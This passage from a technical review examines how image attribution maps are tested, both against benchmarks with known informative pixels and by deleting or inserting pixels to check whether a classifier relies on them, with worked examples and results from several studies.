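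Low agreement by itself shows even less, because the fault may lie with the classifier, the attribution method, the reference or none of them. Precision and coverage should be reported separately, because different kinds of disagreement can give the same Dice score. In the example of the fur and wall pixels, the reference marks only the fur, while an accurate map of the classifier marks both. Precision is 0.5, coverage is 1 and Dice is 0.67. If instead two pixels are exact copies and the classifier uses only one, the reference marks both and the map marks one, so precision is 1, coverage is 0.5 and Dice is again 0.67. Both classifiers classify perfectly and both maps are correct. Low precision is a reason to look for suppressors, for pixels that are informative only in combination, and for effects the reference was too weak to detect. Low coverage suggests redundant pixels or a gradient that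 has levelled off.

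## Testing attribution methods on images whose informative pixels are known

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels an attribution map ought to mark. Researchers therefore draw artificial images or edit real ones, so that they know the answer before they compute any map. They can then measure a map's errors instead of judging by eye whether it looks sensible. The known answer can be any of three things:

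- Where the researchers put the class signal. This describes the data. A classifier trained on the images may use only part of the signal, or may use other pixels to remove noise from it.
- Which region a classifier had to use. The researchers make every other clue to the label worthless, so a classifier needs that region to reach high accuracy.
- Which pixels a hand-built network uses. The researchers choose the weights themselves, so they know what the network computes.

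Whether an attribution map is correct depends on what it is supposed to show. Suppose it marks a wall pixel that the classifier uses to correct for the lighting. Marking that pixel is an error if the map should show where the class signal lies, but correct if it should show what the classifier computes.

### T and L shapes on noise

Clark and colleagues built the XAI-TRIS benchmark from images of 64 by 64 pixels with T and L shapes. The correct answers for an attribution method are the pixels where they put the class signal. An older benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues also included suppressors, but a linear classifier could solve it. XAI-TRIS has one linear task and three that require a nonlinear classifier.

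| Task | What the images contain | Pixels in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the upper left or an L at the lower right, added to the background | Both positions |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background | Both positions |
| Moving shapes | A thinner T or L, randomly placed and turned | The shape in that image |
| Exclusive-or | Both shapes, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the signs agree | Both shapes |

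Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise at every pixel, blurred noise, and grey versions of ImageNet photographs. This makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each, with 36,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. In the multiplicative task on noise, each pixel's average brightness is the same in both classes and only its spread differs, so a map of mean differences would be blank.

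The blurred noise creates suppressors. The blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, so the noise at two points 10 pixels apart has a correlation of about 0.78. A classifier can therefore estimate the noise on a shape from the pixels beside it, and classifiers appear to do so. In the linear task, the shape has a weight of 0.03 in the image on independent noise and only 0.02 on blurred noise. Yet logistic regression, a linear classifier, got 89.7 per cent of the images right on independent noise and 100 per cent on blurred noise.

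Clark and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without convolutions) and a convolutional network. For each task they looked for a shape strength that gave an average accuracy of at least 80 per cent, and the resulting accuracies ranged from 85.8 to 100 per cent. They then ran sixteen attribution methods, mostly with default settings and a reference image of zeros. These included the gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, several approximations of Shapley values, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. As controls, they used four maps made from two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random noise and the image itself.

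No method was best across all tasks. Most methods did worse on blurred noise than on independent noise, most clearly when the score was the share of attribution inside a moving shape. Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. The lower scores are a fair criticism of the maps as guides to the data, but not as descriptions of the classifiers, which may use the background.

The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on moving shapes and in the exclusive-or task when the background was blurred noise. It did so because the shapes have edges blurred by only 1.5 pixels, while the background is blurred by 10, so a filter that responds to abrupt changes finds little except the shapes. The moving shapes also had to be very strong before the classifiers could learn them, and Clark and colleagues say these results "may be taken with a pinch of salt" because objects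 in real images seldom stand out so much.

How well the methods do also depends on the measure. Clark and colleagues say that popular methods often fail to do significantly better than random maps and edge filters. This fits some of the results for earth mover's distance and mass. But they also took the highest-scoring pixels, as many as there are in the answer key, and counted how many were in the key. On this measure, most methods beat the controls in most settings. Scores can't be compared across tasks. In the linear task, the two fixed shapes cover at least an eighth of the image, so a random map gets a higher mass score than in a task with a moving shape, which covers much less.

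Two classifiers can be about equally accurate and still have maps of very different quality. On moving shapes with blurred noise, the multilayer perceptron reached 99.5 per cent accuracy and the convolutional network 100 per cent, but the convolutional network's maps generally matched the known informative pixels better. LIME failed with all the classifiers at this image size, although it did better on an 8 by 8 version.

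*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) had already shown that gradients can mark uninformative pixels when the signal's position varies. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks stacked in random order, one with the digit that determines the class and one with a meaningless pattern. With ordinary training, the gradient marked both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradient mostly marked the digit, possibly because a classifier that has to look for a digit in either place remains sensitive to changes in both.

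### The answer key for exclusive-or

The ground truth for the exclusive-or task matches the definition by Wilming and colleagues only if pixels count as informative when they depend on the class jointly. Applying the definition literally, to one pixel at a time, would leave no informative pixels, so every pixel highlighted on any map would be a false positive.

Counting joint dependence puts both shapes back in the key. On blurred noise, it also adds the background pixels beside them, because these help a classifier work out the signs. These pixels are the suppressors that the benchmark is supposed to exclude. The key is still usable because Clark and colleagues know where they put the shapes, but no statistical test of the finished images would produce the same key.

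PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best in this task, though Clark and colleagues left out their results for the convolutional network, which had trouble learning the task in the software these methods need. Both methods learn a template from the training images, and in this task the two shapes are in the same two places in every image. Both methods did worse on moving shapes, for which a fixed template is little use. A map that always marks the same two places would have been a useful fifth control, because it would get a perfect score in three of the four tasks without any classifier.

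### PatternLocal, brain lesions and tuned settings

PatternLocal, which computes a separate pattern around each image, was meant to do better on nonlinear tasks. Gjølbye and colleagues tested it on three of the XAI-TRIS tasks, leaving out the multiplicative one, with independent and blurred noise. For the multilayer perceptron, it clearly beat all other methods on the exclusive-or task and on moving shapes with independent noise. On moving shapes with blurred noise, it beat the other attribution methods, but the Sobel and Laplace filters did as well or better.

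They also mixed the two kinds of noise in small exclusive-or images and gradually raised the share of blurred noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors, because the strength of the shapes did not change.

Their other test used brain scans with artificial lesions, from a dataset by Oliveira and colleagues. It contains 7,500 slices of 128 by 128 pixels, made from scans of healthy adults. Each slice has three to five bright blobs, and the class depends on whether these are compact or irregular. Gjølbye and colleagues explained a convolutional network whose accuracy was over 90 per cent. PatternLocal and LIME scored regions of similar pixels, while the other methods scored single pixels. The table shows results for whole maps and for only the parts that score above 0.9 after scaling. Distance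 is earth mover's distance as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Mass outside lesions, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Mass outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
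| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

Over whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters and much worse than integrated gradients. Above the threshold, it had the shortest distance, but integrated gradients still put far more of its mass on the lesions, though with large differences between images. Without a threshold, integrated gradients got almost the same distance (0.101) as PatternLocal did with one (0.102). These figures don't support Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks. They do support a narrower claim, that PatternLocal's few strongest regions match the lesions better than LIME's do.

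The comparison also allowed more tuning for some methods than for others. For each dataset and classifier, an automatic search tried 200 configurations and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known informative pixels on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and the gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none. The final scores come from separate test images, so the settings were not fitted to the images used for scoring. But a radiologist cannot choose settings this way for real scans, whose informative pixels are unknown, so the results show only what PatternLocal can achieve with well-chosen settings. One could estimate how well it would work for a user by choosing the settings on one kind of image and testing them on another.

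### Classifiers that use only part of the signal

All these scores assume that the classifier uses the signal the researchers placed. In the linear task, a classifier can succeed by checking only for a T at the upper left. An accurate map for that classifier marks only that corner, although the answer key contains both corners. The map still gets a perfect mass score, but earth mover's distance penalises it. If the shapes are 40 pixels apart, half the mass has to move 40 pixels out of a possible 89, which lowers the score from 1 to about 0.78.

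*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a network was trained on only two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the objects near the edge, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central objects. A map that marked the central object would have matched the design of the data but been wrong about what the network used. Because the training set was so unusually small, the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

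In one earlier dataset, dogs and birds each had their own kind of background, and its creators held that a correct attribution map should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on those images and found that it classified well from the background alone and equally well from the animal alone, so a map that marks the animal is not necessarily wrong.

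A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by comparing two models instead of requiring a correct map for one. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (BAM). They pasted objects of 10 kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then removed the object or the scene to check what each network used.

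| Images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent, so each network depends on its own part of the image. For the same picture, a method should therefore give the dog a higher score in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim call the difference the model contrast score. Two further scores compare images instead of networks:

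- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less attribution from the scene network than the scenery it covers.
- The input independence rate is the share in which attribution barely changes when one adds a dog-like patch optimised to leave the network's output almost the same.

Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important, and that the ranking of methods depended on the score used.

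They also tried to grade importance more finely by putting a dog into all images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. The more classes have the dog, the less it should help classification. The bamboo forest class always had the dog, so they removed it from those images and measured how much accuracy fell. The loss was between 14 and 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in one to six classes, and between −1 and 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. This looks more like a step than a gradual decline. The series can therefore test whether a method separates an important dog from an unimportant one, but not whether it ranks finer differences in importance correctly.

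### Making the other clues worthless

Zhou and colleagues went further and made sure that an accurate classifier had to use a chosen region. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and randomly gave each photograph one of two labels with equal probability. Then they altered part of every photograph labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark. The label no longer depended on the species, so a classifier that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. If each original label is instead kept with probability $r$, such a classifier has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

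The answer key marks every place where an alteration can occur, even in photographs without one, because a missing watermark is also evidence. BAM does not do this, and Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct map can fail when the key marks only the alteration present.

Researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: blurring, changed brightness, shifted hue, pixel noise and watermarks. Seventy per cent of the networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, and for these nearly all the attribution should have been inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its attribution in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. A random map would score 40 per cent, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The methods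 also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

The expectation of nearly 100 per cent may be too strict for some alterations. To tell whether a patch is unusually bright, a network may compare it with the rest of the photograph. The pixels outside the patch then act as suppressors, and an accurate attribution map has to mark them. A watermark has recognisable lettering, so the network needs less comparison to detect it.

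For values of $r$ above 0.5, the birds regain some association with the label, and the network may use both. Shapley values for accuracy then give a lower limit. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 with the altered region, whether or not it also sees the rest, and 0.5 with neither. With the rest alone it reaches at most $r$. Averaging over the two orders of adding the parts, the region's share of the credit is

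$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\right]}{1-0.5} = 1.5-a \;\ge\; 1.5-r$$

where $a$ is the accuracy without the region. At $r = 0.8$ the region should receive at least 70 per cent. In 120 further networks, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as one would expect, but it showed no such trend for the other alterations, even though the method is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

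Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, for instance by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, although the networks depended just as much on small ones. A method tested only on conspicuous signals may therefore look more reliable than it is, and people need maps most for artefacts they would otherwise miss. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining the real model: training another model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it.

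### A network with weights set by hand

Even a region that a classifier has to use leaves some doubt about which of its pixels matter. Zhang and colleagues removed that doubt by setting the weights of a network themselves. Its images have coloured patches on a plain background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. To recognise a colour it first needs to recognise a number. The function

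$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 for all others, so $I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)$ is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Write $I_R$, $I_G$ and $I_B$ for three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of the target colour. Then $\text{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$ is 1 only if all three match. Further layers add up the matching pixels. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

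Every patch pixel matters equally here. Pixels of the target colour raise the probability of that class, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it. A method passes if its map reaches an F1 score of 0.5. F1 combines precision and coverage in the same way as Dice, but Zhang and colleagues calculate it from continuous scores. They got the following results:

- DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values based on DeepLIFT, passed when they ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when they scored positive or negative evidence separately.
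- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that cut the image into regions.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black reference, (0, 0, 0), but passed when the reference was the exact background colour, (20, 20, 20).
- Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence, the only kind it can show, against a smoothed answer key.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the third result that research should concentrate on finding correct reference images. But the result follows partly from the arithmetic of integrated gradients, which gives a score of zero to every pixel that matches the reference. When the reference is the exact background colour, only patch pixels can have nonzero scores, so the choice of reference reveals where the patches are. Photographs have no single background colour that could be used this way.

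Researchers can also use a hand-built network to check other tests of attribution methods. An insertion test adds pixels in order of their scores and measures how the output rises. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between this test's ranking of methods and the ranking based on the known answer. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02.

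Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that a method can go wrong on a network whose workings are fully known. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks, which are unlikely to respond to one exact shade and ignore the shade next to it, as the test network does.

### Photographs edited by AI tools

A more recent test uses real photographs in which an AI tool changed only one known region. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector to distinguish AI-generated product-review photographs from genuine ones, then tested whether attribution maps for the detector would find the edited region. On 200 edited photographs, they compared these maps with three control maps: random scores, a blob in the centre and an edge filter. They scored each map by average precision, which measures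 how well it ranks edited pixels above the rest.

| Map | Average precision | Mass inside the edit | Peak inside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centred blob | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edge filter | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |

The region ensemble, a method by Kuturin and colleagues, combines three maps and fits the result to regions of similar pixels. Its average precision of 0.466 is no real improvement on the 0.462 of a blob unrelated to the detector, though it would have looked like a success if the study had compared its maps only with random scores. The edge filter's peak fell inside the edit more often than that of any attribution method that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs. Mass was the only measure on which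 some attribution methods, led by occlusion, beat all three controls.

The answer key marks the region that each tool was instructed to change, but one tool often changed other parts of the image too. For the 183 edits by that tool, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the region, compared with about 1 per cent or less for the other two. The detector was also trained on wholly generated images and recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fakes, so there is little reason to expect its maps to mark the edit in the other 125.

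How well a map matched the edited region was a poor guide to what the detector relied on. Occlusion had modest average precision, but blurring the areas it marked lowered the detector's output clearly more than blurring random areas did. Kuturin and colleagues found no clear difference between the effects of blurring the centred blob and blurring random areas.

The blob's success depends on the size of the edits. For the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble had an average precision of 0.336 and the blob 0.290. For the 8 with the largest edits, the blob was ahead by 0.925 to 0.743, because a very large edit almost always covers the centre. Eight photographs are too few to measure that gap well, but its direction is expected. The same map can therefore look better or worse depending on the size of the objects in a benchmark.

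## Testing whether the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels

Testing whether a classifier relies on the pixels a map highlights requires changing those pixels and running the classifier again. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) made this into a general test for heatmaps in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They replaced patches of a photograph with random values, starting with the patch that had the highest heatmap score, and recorded the class score after each replacement. They then compared the fall in class score with the fall when patches were replaced in random order. Researchers call this procedure pixel flipping.

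### Deletion and insertion

The two most common versions are deletion and insertion. Deletion has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class $t$, and sort the $N$ pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first $k$ pixels with those of a reference image, such as a black one. Call the result $x^{(k)}$.
3. Record the probability of class $t$ for $x^{(k)}$.
4. Do this for every $k$ and take the average, which is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed:

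$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion starts from the reference image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. An invented image with five patches gives these curves:

| Patches removed or restored | Deletion, map's order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, map's order |
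|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

The score of 0.22 is informative only when compared with the 0.44 for a random order, because a random order would also score low with a classifier that loses confidence at the slightest damage to the image.

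Samek and colleagues measured the area above the curve instead, so for them a large number is good:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

Samek and colleagues averaged this over 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They stopped after removing $L = 100$ patches of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7 per cent of the image, because the order of the unimportant patches matters little. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On one collection, removing patches in the order of the gradient map did less damage than removing them at random. The network had been trained on a different collection, and they suspect that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs.

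### Replacement, patch size, order and class

The best order of removal depends on what replaces the pixels, even when the classifier is just a weighted sum. Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the image (0.6, 0.9). Turning pixels 1 and 2 black lowers the output by 1.2 and 0.9 respectively, so pixel 1 should go first. Turning them mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.2 and 0.4, so pixel 2 should go first. Integrated gradients gives the first pair of numbers with a black reference image and the second pair with a mid-grey one. A deletion test with black pixels therefore favours maps computed with a black reference.

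*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of this kind for all linear models. When zeros replace the deleted pixels, the best deletion score goes to gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages random masks weighted by the classifier's output). When random noise is added instead, it goes to the gradient and SmoothGrad. The paper also tests over 15 methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking changed markedly from one replacement to another, so anyone who wants a particular method to rank first can probably find a replacement that produces that result.

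Patch size matters because a network can react strongly to scattered changes that a person would barely notice. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients at first made the output fall faster than any other order, but the curve then levelled off. The paper connects this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network. The early fall may therefore reflect the network's weakness to such changes more than the location of the evidence it uses. Removing whole patches reduces this problem, but it can't show which part of a patch mattered.

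One can also remove the least important pixels first. The longer the probability then stays high, the better the map. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined the two orders with two kinds of replacement content, one taken from a random training image and the other generated by a diffusion model to match the surroundings.

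| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most important | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient |
| Training image | Least important | Relevance propagation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | Relevance propagation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient |

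Integrated gradients came first in two of these tests and last in the other two.

For signed maps, "most important" is ambiguous because pixels can count for or against a class. In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) masked face photographs in order of absolute relevance. In some networks that classified gender, accuracy rose slightly when 31.6 per cent of the pixels had been masked. They connect the uneven accuracy curve with the signs of the scores. Masking by absolute value can remove positive pixels before negative ones, so the remaining pixels are more likely to count against the class and push the network towards the wrong label.

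Deletion and insertion scores should use the probability of the class that the map explains. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten sets of maps on ImageNet, once for the predicted class and once for the true one. On both of their networks, every set had lower deletion and insertion scores with the true class. A lower deletion score suggests a better map, but a lower insertion score suggests a worse one. Both scores probably fell because a network assigns a low probability to the true class of a photograph it misclassifies, whatever the map marks.

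### Images unlike the training data

Pixel flipping blacks out the highlighted pixels, which produces an image unlike any in the training set. If the predicted probability then falls, the classifier may have relied on those pixels, or it may respond badly to blacked-out areas. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this problem one of the method's most fatal flaws.

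An image made only of replacement values should leave a classifier undecided, but Picard and colleagues found that the classifier confidently predicted some class for most replacements. Black or grey pixels can act as evidence for a class even though they look empty to a person.

How much a damaged image disrupts a network's prediction also depends on the network's training. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks of the same architecture. One still gave the right class a high probability even when constant patches covered most of the photograph, because its training had included heavily altered images and it had learned to ignore such patches. To measure the effect, they removed patches at random and averaged the probability of the original class, which is also the score that a random map gets in the deletion test. The kind of replacement affected this average most, with a typical variation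 of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037).

Realistic replacements can also make the test misleading. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate map highlights the snow, so the test removes it, but the image generator fills the hole with more snow. The probability of "husky" stays high, and the accurate map fails the test. When the test removes the dog, the generator may replace it with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

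Among the standard replacements tested, those that removed more information also made the images less familiar to the network. The proposed alternative is an image optimised so that the input to the network's last layer is close to zero. It offers a better compromise between removing information and keeping the images familiar, but each network needs its own replacement image.

Insertion scores depended much less on the replacement, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. A stable ranking may therefore show mainly which maps make the image resemble the training data fastest.

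### What the shape of the hole gives away

Training a new classifier on images with the highlighted pixels removed avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but the holes themselves can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, imagine a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the hole is on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A new classifier can use the hole's position to identify the class and stay perfectly accurate, as if the removed pixels had not mattered.

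They measured the size of this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave a network only the masks, which were black where a pixel was to be removed and white elsewhere. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

Mutual information separates the two sources. If $M$ is the mask, $x'$ the image after removal and replacement, and $C$ the class, then

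$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a new classifier can become. The first term on the right is the information contributed by the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information revealed by the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the finished image. When every removed pixel has the same fixed value, the mask is easy to see, so the third term is about zero and almost nothing offsets the second.

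### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the best-known test that involves training a new classifier. ROAR removes a given share of the pixels, those with the highest attribution scores, from every training and test image, then trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. It repeats the training five times for each attribution method and each share of pixels. Because the new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy reflects lost information rather than the images' unfamiliar appearance.

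ROAR never runs the original classifier on the altered images, so it measures how much information the highlighted pixels carry in the data. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point, that retraining shows how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

Suppose the classifier is $f = x_1$ and pixel 2 is an exact copy of pixel 1. An accurate map marks only pixel 1. When ROAR removes that pixel and retrains, the new classifier uses pixel 2, and accuracy doesn't change. The accurate map therefore scores no better than one that marks a blank corner. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy might not fall until all redundant features are removed. A drop in accuracy is thus better evidence than no drop, though even a drop doesn't establish that the original classifier used the removed pixels.

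*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy held steady until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. These maps may have marked unimportant pixels. Alternatively, the removed pixels may have been scattered among neighbours with nearly the same values, or the pattern of removed pixels may have revealed the class. In the same experiment, smoothing another method's maps was enough to improve its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and its successor, ROAD.

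### Interpolation and symmetric scores

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", hides the mask instead of retraining. Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Some neighbours are missing too, so the software solves these equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't identify the replaced pixels by their perfect regularity. A network trained to find the replaced pixels almost never made a mistake when they were filled with a fixed value, but it was much less accurate when they were interpolated.

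The test then runs the original classifier on these images, which brings it back to the question of reliance. Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods, all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, and correlated the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Fixed value | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
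| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Evaluating one method took 42 seconds, compared with about 100 minutes for ROAR. The agreement between the two tests is a good sign, but they could share a bias. Interpolation restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly, since direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, but it removes the detail inside a large patch. This would favour blurry maps, whose top-scoring pixels lie together.

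Blücher and colleagues accept that the two orders disagree and combine them. Their symmetric relevance gain is the area between the curves:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most first}}$$

A random map scores zero on average, whichever replacement is used, because reversing a random order gives another random order. In the five-patch example, the least-first curve is the insertion curve read backwards, since restoring the top two patches gives the same picture as removing the other three. The area under the least-first curve is 0.56, so the gain is 0.34. Many papers report insertion minus deletion, which differs from the gain by the same amount for every map of a given image. With one fixed reference image, the two scores therefore rank the methods identically.

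Blücher and colleagues found consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies. Picard and colleagues tried the score with more attribution methods and other replacements and did not find it entirely consistent. The score removes effects of the replacement that are the same for all maps, but it can't remove effects that favour one map over another, as in the weighted sum with black and grey pixels.

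### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show the effect of these choices in a medical application. Their classifier sorts breast scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others (attention). Unlike other networks, it allows attention masking, which removes a patch from the computation so that nothing has to replace it.

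The deletion scores for three of the seven methods and a random order were as follows. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

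HiResCAM looks no better than chance with black patches, but is clearly better than chance with attention masking. The "black" was far outside the range of intensities in any test scan, so it probably ruined the prediction whichever patches it covered, making it impossible to distinguish good maps from bad ones.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the top-ranked method is sometimes Grad-CAM and sometimes Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention across layers with the gradient of the class. The two methods differ by at most 0.010, well within the confidence intervals, so this is weak evidence of a changed ranking. The evidence is also weak for the first 30 per cent of the curve, where Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.110 to 0.117 although the two methods tie over the full curve.

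A more striking reversal comes from the class. Some transformer methods produce one map per image, whatever the class. To compare like with like, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of the other methods over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then went from 0.336 to 0.475, from joint first to last among the methods, though still ahead of the random order. Much of its lead had come from knowing which class to explain. (The averaged version also uses absolute gradients, so it is not quite the same method.)

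The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the results come from one network and one task.

### Overlap and reliance in heart ultrasound

Deletion tests a whole ranking of pixels. Another test is to choose a region in advance, such as an organ that an expert has outlined, and check separately whether the map marks it and whether the model relies on it. Han and Kim (2026) did this for the heart's left ventricle in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. Their models use ultrasound video to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. This is video regression rather than image classification, but both checks still apply.

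Han and Kim compared a video transformer with a convolutional network on a public test set of 1,276 adults. The convolutional network was more accurate, with an average validation error of 4.69 against the transformer's 6.82. An expert had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each video, one with the heart full and one with it contracted. Both kinds of map are 7 by 7 cells, so Han and Kim put the outline on the same grid, kept the top 30 per cent of each map and calculated what share of that lay inside the ventricle. They measured the chance level by scoring random maps in the same way.

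To measure reliance, they filled the ventricle's cells with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This keeps the typical brightness but destroys the structure, whereas black cells would have been a signal in their own right. They did the same to an equally large control region, and compared how far each ablation moved the estimate:

$$u = |\text{EF}_{\text{ventricle replaced}} - \text{EF}_0| - |\text{EF}_{\text{control replaced}} - \text{EF}_0|$$

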